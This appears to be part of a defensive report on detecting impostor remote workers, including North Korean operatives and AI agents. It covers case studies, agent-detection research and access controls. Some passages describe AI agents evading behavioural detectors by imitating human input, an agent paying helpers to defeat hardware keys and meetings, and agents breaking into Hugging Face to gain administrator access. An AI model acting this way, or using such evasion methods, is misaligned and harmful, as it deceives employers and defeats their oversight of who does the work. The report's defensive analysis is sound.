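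These errors affect some groups more than others. One of the five products rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than average. NIST now requires face-matching software to perform no more than 25 percent worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. It also requires vendors to publish their test results, which employers can ask to see.

Employers may also suspect applicants because of where they seem to come from. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin or, in many cases, by citizenship status. Welling and colleagues advise applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and recording objective reasons for suspicion, such as inconsistent identity data, instead of reacting to an accent or a surname. They also warn against demanding more documents than Form I-9 requires, so employers that want stronger identity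 proofing need to keep it separate from that form. Clumsy English has become a particularly poor warning sign because AI can remove it from a false application, while an honest immigrant who writes without help may still show it.

Some disabled people cannot turn their head on request, keep their face in the frame or speak easily on a video call. They could fail a liveness check or seem to match the alert's warning about applicants who refuse video. NIST recommends trusted referees, trained staff who can help people prove their identity another way. It says they may be needed by people such as those who are disabled, older or homeless, and victims of identity theft. Without that help, someone whose identity an operative has stolen could look suspicious when applying for jobs themselves.

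Biometric checks also collect data that an applicant cannot replace if it leaks. NIST requires services to obtain explicit consent and to publish how long they keep the data and how they delete it. But someone who needs the job may not feel free to refuse, so employers should offer an alternative. Under IAL2, a trained person can instead compare the applicant with their photograph, or the service can mail the applicant a code. Proof-of-human credentials could reduce how much employers learn about applicants, but *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design excludes anyone without a suitable phone or an official digital identity.

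In-person meetings are hardest on people who live far away, to whom remote work often matters most. They are also expensive. Suppose a trip costs $1,000 and one new hire in 100 is an impostor. Meeting every new hire would then cost $100,000 for each impostor it could expose. In the Wang case, the companies lost about $30,000 each to legal fees, repairs and other damage, on top of average wages of around $50,000. On these figures, meeting every new hire would not quite pay for itself, but a meeting would be easy to justify for an engineer who will work on a defence contractor's files. The employer should pay for the trip, because an honest applicant who cannot afford the fare might otherwise seem to have something to hide.

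## Access limits and monitoring after hiring

An operative who passes the hiring checks still uses a company laptop and account every day, and both create records. Investigators have identified operatives from those records, though usually after someone was already suspicious for another reason. Most of the signs appear because a person is working from far away through borrowed equipment, so some would be absent with an AI agent. The effectiveness of limits on what an account can open, copy or approve depends much less on who or what is using it.

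### Five workers identified in 2026

The security firm Huntress helped identify five likely North Korean workers at its partner organisations in 2026, in jobs that included IT, sales and medicine. Its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes the evidence in each case.

Three remote workers in Australian healthcare presented themselves as Chinese. Their employer already suspected them in February, and Huntress reviewed six months of their account records. All three had logged in through Astrill VPN, which earlier investigations had linked to North Korean operatives, and through a commercial proxy service that routes customers' traffic through other internet addresses. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC. That is 9 a.m. in North Korea, but also 8 a.m. in China and mid-morning in Sydney, so the peak alone is weak evidence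 of where they were.

Their identity papers were stronger evidence. Two of the workers had photographs of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill in their online folders. Both passports came from Shenzhen and had issue dates one day apart, and both workers supposedly lived on the same street. Someone had photographed the two passports eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. The backs of the two identity cards showed the same damage, so whoever prepared the papers had probably photographed one card twice. Anyone who checked one worker's papers at a time would have missed all these matches. Comparing new papers with those already on file takes little work, and few other signs in these cases are as hard to explain innocently as these matches.

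In August, another security vendor warned a financial services company about the fourth worker, who had just joined. The laptop's records showed that on 31 July it connected to a travel router, then to a home network, and about four hours later to a KVM device. It then switched permanently from wireless to a wired connection, as a machine with a fixed place in a laptop farm would. A few days later someone attached a video capture card, which can feed any video into a meeting as if it came from a webcam. The company confirmed that the worker had been reluctant to appear on camera and had refused to show the room.

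Huntress then searched its other partners' computers for the same two devices, which led it to a sales and marketing employee whom another company had hired 13 days earlier. The worker's papers combined a real person's details with an altered photograph. Links and passwords for the worker's weekly Zoom meetings were on a public text-sharing site, presumably so that accomplices could join.

Only this last case began with a search rather than a warning or suspicion. Windows can log every device plugged in, so the search takes little effort, but looking for two product names will miss other hardware. An alert for any device not on an approved list would be more reliable.

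Employers often don't notice that they have hired an operative. The security firm CrowdStrike said that most of the customers it had warned were completely unaware, according to ITPro's *North Korean insider attacks are skyrocketing*. Some customers objected that the suspect was one of their senior developers.

### Twenty laptops in one home, and a fake start-up

An employer sees only its own laptop at one address, but Nisos was able to observe a whole laptop farm in 2025 by sending a specially prepared laptop to Joseph, the operative who had applied for a job at Nisos. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* reports about 40 devices on the home network, 20 of them active in the farm, and pictures from the laptop's camera of what looked like a closet full of equipment. Each laptop under KVM control represented an employee at a different company. Nisos recognised several US companies among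 the victims and warned them. When it asked for its laptop back, Joseph gave a return address that matched neither his résumé nor the place where the laptop had gone.

Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes another group of operators, probably based in China, who maintained at least 22 personas and very likely worked for ten or more organisations at the same time. No single employer could have seen this, but a security firm or payroll company with many clients has a better chance, because it can notice when the same equipment or bank account appears at several of them.

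*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, a study published in August 2026, describes how the researchers Eldritch and García posed as the managers of a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three operatives as developers. A recruiter for the operatives supplied the first, who recommended the second, who recommended the third. The researchers gave each of them a virtual desktop, which is a computer that runs on a server and appears in a window, and recorded everything that happened on it.

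On the first day, the developers checked the machines' specifications and the location that websites would detect. One developer installed remote desktop software and accidentally synchronised his own Google account with the machine, which exposed his saved data. The team shared one-time login codes through a website. They relied heavily on ChatGPT, using it to complete assignments they did not understand instead of asking their managers. One developer sent a driving licence that carried the invisible watermark of Google's image generator.

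The study is too small to give error rates, and it had no honest developers for comparison. The researchers also deliberately cut the network and hid the cursor, so the recordings are a poor guide to how well operatives normally work. The chain of recommendations is more worrying than anything on the desktops. Eldritch and García warn that several operatives in one company could eventually sway code reviews and approvals. An employer that treats a colleague's recommendation as vetting would make that easier.

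### Amazon's delayed keystrokes

Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, told Bloomberg in December 2025 about an administrator supplied by a staffing agency. The agency believed the worker lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the usual few dozen. Amazon watched the worker for several days and obtained the job application before reaching its conclusion.

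It is unclear exactly what the software measured. Data from a laptop in Arizona should reach Amazon's Seattle headquarters equally fast wherever the typist is, so the software must somehow have registered the delay between the typist and the laptop. A bad home connection can also add a tenth of a second. The delay was a good reason to look more closely, which is how Amazon used it, but other employers could not easily copy the method from this description.

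Amazon also compares employees' work in the office with their remote work. Kell (2025), in *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, reports Schmidt's observation that the impostors' code is "markedly lower" in quality in the office than when they work remotely. This comparison may remain useful for longer than the keystroke delay. It would also expose an employee who secretly hands the job to an AI agent, provided that the employee cannot use the agent in the office.

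### Signals that an agent would remove

The signals in these cases detect four different things, and an agent would affect each of them differently.

| What the signal detects | Examples | If an agent did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A remote location | VPN logins, delayed keystrokes, a working day in another time zone | Largely disappears if the agent runs nearby |
| Shared equipment | KVM hardware, many laptops in one house, papers photographed together | Remains as long as a facilitator hosts the laptop |
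| Several people behind one account | Shared login codes, meeting links on a public site | Fades, except where a stand-in takes the calls |
| Harmful acts | Bulk copying, bank accounts opened in other names | Remains, and may happen faster |

An AI agent running in a data centre near the company laptop would not add the network delay that can reveal a distant operator, and its activity would not have to stop during North Korean sleeping hours. Its connection might still look unusual, because few employees work from a data centre. Shared equipment is a better signal, because a company laptop has to be kept somewhere and anyone paid to host one has a reason to host more.

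Employers have reason to monitor for harmful acts, whoever commits them. DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* describes operatives who used employers' laptops to open bank accounts under unrelated names, apparently to get past banks' location checks. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insiders, raises an alert when an employee opens far more accounts than their peers, often more than five in 60 days. It rates the alert as only moderately good, both at catching operatives and at avoiding false alarms.

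Speed and parallel activity might reveal an agent. If an account submits code while its owner is talking in a meeting, or edits ten files in different projects within a minute, it seems to have more than one worker behind it. This would have been strong evidence a few years ago, but it is weaker now that an honest engineer may have several agents working in the background during a meeting.

### Typing, mouse movements and code

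*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether software can recognise an AI agent by how it uses a web page. Seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the study. The students typed slowly and unevenly, and moved the mouse continuously. The agents pasted text or typed it with gaps of a few milliseconds between keystrokes, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. A classifier trained on these differences had an F1 score of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught.

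The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the classifier was tested on a task that was not in its training data. An employee's work varies far more than three tasks do, so an employer should expect results nearer these lower scores. Adding browser and computer details raised the score back above 0.93, but those details partly reflected the machines used in the experiment.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors built to separate people from ordinary bots often fail on agents. Three of the four models tested misclassified 30 to 39 percent of agent sessions as human. With a third category for agents, the models identified every agent session, even when the agents replayed cursor movements recorded from real people. However, the human recordings came from people solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while the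 agents filled in forms and read pages, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The researchers also attribute the signal the models detected to the automation software that delivered the clicks, not the agent's reasoning, so an agent that used other software might not show it.

Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, and it has already begun. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that the released version of Wang and colleagues' classifier labeled an agent "human" when the agent imitated human input. Agents that write code may not use a mouse at all, which would leave such a classifier with nothing to measure.

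Employers can also look for signs of an AI agent in the work itself. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,580 proposed code changes by agents with 6,618 by people, after removing the labels that agents add to their work. The best model separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions of the changes rather than the code, so an employee who writes their own descriptions for an agent's code would remove most of that signal.

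Testing on a balanced sample can also make a detector look more reliable than it would be in practice, where agents may account for only a small share of the work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million code changes from 1,226 projects for *Agent or Human?*. Agents had openly signed 5.9 percent of the changes, and the researchers tested detectors with agent work at that share. The best detector had an AUC of 85.9 percent, where guessing scores 50, yet at most a third of the changes it flagged carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work. Detectors also did much worse on Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, when they had not been trained on its changes. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can help a reviewer decide what to look at first, but cannot replace a record made at the time of the change.

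### An honest employee who uses AI all day

Even a perfect agent detector would not distinguish impostors from other employees, because it would also flag many honest ones. The main case in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a well-meaning employee who installs an agent to get more done, without asking the IT department and often without knowing that there is a policy.

The paper also explains why behaviour alone is not enough to detect an agent. An agent on a laptop keeps a connection open to an online service and runs commands, but so does ordinary automation, such as a program that downloads and installs software packages. For any agent, a programmer can write a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but talks to a service with no AI in it. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. In the paper's tests, two simple behavioural rules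 flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checks whether the program is talking to a known AI service, flagged none of the twins and found every test agent in most runs. It caught an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. The test used 12 artificial agents on one workstation, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector would fail in a large company.

The detector looks for agents on the company's laptop, so it would miss an employee who runs one on a private computer or a crew that controls the laptop through a KVM device. It checks only whether unapproved AI software is present, which might be less than an employer wants to know. When it finds some, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge and does not block anything. That suits the honest majority, but it would also let an impostor claim not to have known about the policy, which is plausible because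 it is usually true of people who say it.

An honest employee who uses agents differs from an impostor mostly in having permission and understanding the work. An employer can allow agents but require each to work under its own identity, so that the record shows which changes came from the agent and which from the person. Agent activity outside those identities is then more suspicious. *AI Identity* (2026) recommends a registry with a named owner for every such identity, because an agent may respond differently to the same request each time and cannot be identified by its behaviour. The employer can also ask the employee, in a live conversation, to explain a recent change and then modify it. Someone who directs agents competently should be able to do this even if they typed none of the code. An honest but weak engineer might not, so a bad answer is a reason to discuss the work with them before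 calling security.

### Limits that apply whoever holds the account

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that insider activity is meant to look normal, and that a detection model trained on one company's staff rarely works well at another. Several controls avoid these problems because they work even if the employer doesn't know who, or what, is using the account.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access that its current work needs, so that a developer with no need for payroll records can't open or leak them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a strict version for agents. Each agent gets its own short-lived identity and a permission that names the person it acts for, the task, the tools, the places where it may send data, a budget and an expiry date. If it passes work to another agent, it can pass on only part of its own permission. *The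 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials, and that cloud platforms should tie them to a trusted environment so that stolen ones do not work elsewhere. An agent secretly using an employee's login avoids these limits and has all of the employee's access, so permissions that expire with the task make sense for people as well.

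Staged access gives a new employee test data and minor projects first, and sensitive systems later. The two workers whom Huntress identified in August were discovered within about two weeks of starting, so even a one-month waiting period would have kept them away from anything important. It would not have stopped the operatives who stayed for 10 to 18 months, and an AI agent loses nothing by waiting. More access should therefore require a fresh check as well as a waiting period, such as an in-person meeting to confirm that the employee is the person who was interviewed.

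Hardware-bound login keys are small devices holding a secret that never leaves them. At Amazon, an employee needs the key, a PIN and a computer that the company trusts, according to Kell. One-time codes are easy to pass around, as the developers at the fake start-up did, but a key can only be in one place at a time. If the key also requires a touch, somebody has to be there to touch it. A facilitator can do this, but a farm with 20 laptops and four logins a day on each would need 80 touches a day, on the schedules of 20 employers. The employer also has to disable weaker ways of logging in, or the crew will use those.

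Code review keeps new code out of a product until a colleague has approved it. This catches careless work and some sabotage, but it doesn't protect data that the code's author can already read. The reviewer must also be independent. If operatives were hired on one another's recommendations, they can approve one another's changes, so the employer should assign reviewers rather than let authors choose them. An AI agent can also write more code in a night than a colleague can read properly in a day, so a limit on the size of each change would help.

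Limits on bulk export block or delay the copying of large amounts of data. They work well against a thief who downloads everything in the first week, and against someone who runs an AI agent on a private computer, since the company's files have to be copied there first. They work less well against an ordinary operative, who takes data out through screen recordings and a KVM device without copying any files. A daily cap on how many records an account can open limits how much data an operative can take this way.

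Removing a worker's access quickly limits the damage, though it can't recover data that has already been stolen. *Rising From the Ashes* warns that every extra minute can mean more stolen data, and that having a person review each alert first is too slow. An employer could automatically suspend an account when it starts copying data in bulk and have someone review the case within the hour. An honest employee suspended by mistake would then lose an hour's work. The employer also has to shut off whatever the worker set up, including access keys and agents that keep running after the worker has left. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running agent its own lasting ID and logging everything it does, which would show what still needs to be switched off.

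### How the limits work in the four cases

Hardware keys and a record of attached devices help most against an assisted impostor, who depends on controlling a laptop remotely. With hardware keys, the crew needs a facilitator who is available all day, and the KVM device used to control the laptop appears in the record.

In secret delegation, the keys don't help, because the person the company hired is at the desk. Device records also show nothing unusual unless the agent needs extra hardware. The employer has to rely on export limits, software that looks for unapproved agents, and conversations about the work. If the agent's work is good and stays on the company's laptop, the only harm may be a broken policy, although the agent's provider may still receive confidential data.

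An agent can pay people to touch the security key and attend meetings, but least privilege and independent review still limit what it can do with the account. Relying on helpers is also a weakness when the employer expands access only after new checks, because the agent needs the same person to come back months later.

An agent alone could not touch a security key or collect the laptop that goes with it. If it got in another way, such as through a leaked login, limiting exports and removing its access quickly would matter most, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in only about two days.

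These limits do not prevent wage fraud, because a crew or an agent that does acceptable work within narrow permissions can keep drawing a salary. A company that cares mainly about its data may accept that risk, but it cannot do so if it also has to comply with sanctions.

### Three checks and one helper

Combining several checks looks very effective in theory. Suppose 1,000 impostors go through an in-person meeting, a laptop handover and a login key that somebody has to touch, and each check misses 30 percent of them. If the misses are unrelated, 300 impostors pass the first check, 90 pass the second and 27, or 2.7 percent of the original group, pass all three.

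All three checks, however, require somebody to be physically present. Suppose 300 of 1,000 impostors have a paid helper who attends the meeting, signs for the laptop and touches the key, while the other 700 have nobody. Each check still misses 30 percent of the impostors, but all three miss the same 300, so the combined miss rate is also 30 percent. The real rate probably lies between this and the rate for checks that fail independently. The table keeps each check's miss rate at 30 percent and varies the share of impostors with a helper who defeats all three.

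| Impostors with such a helper | Missed by all three checks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

Unless such helpers are rare, the combined miss rate is close to the share of impostors who have one. More checks of the same kind would barely lower it, and they would add false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest employees, independently of the other checks, three checks wrongly flag almost 6 percent.

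A check that the helper cannot influence catches many more impostors. If the employer also asks the person on the payroll to explain and change their own code, and this misses 30 percent of the impostors with helpers, the number who get through falls from 300 to 90. An employer can find out how often its checks miss the same impostors by sending one hired stand-in through all of them. Testing each check separately would show a 30 percent miss rate every time without revealing this overlap.
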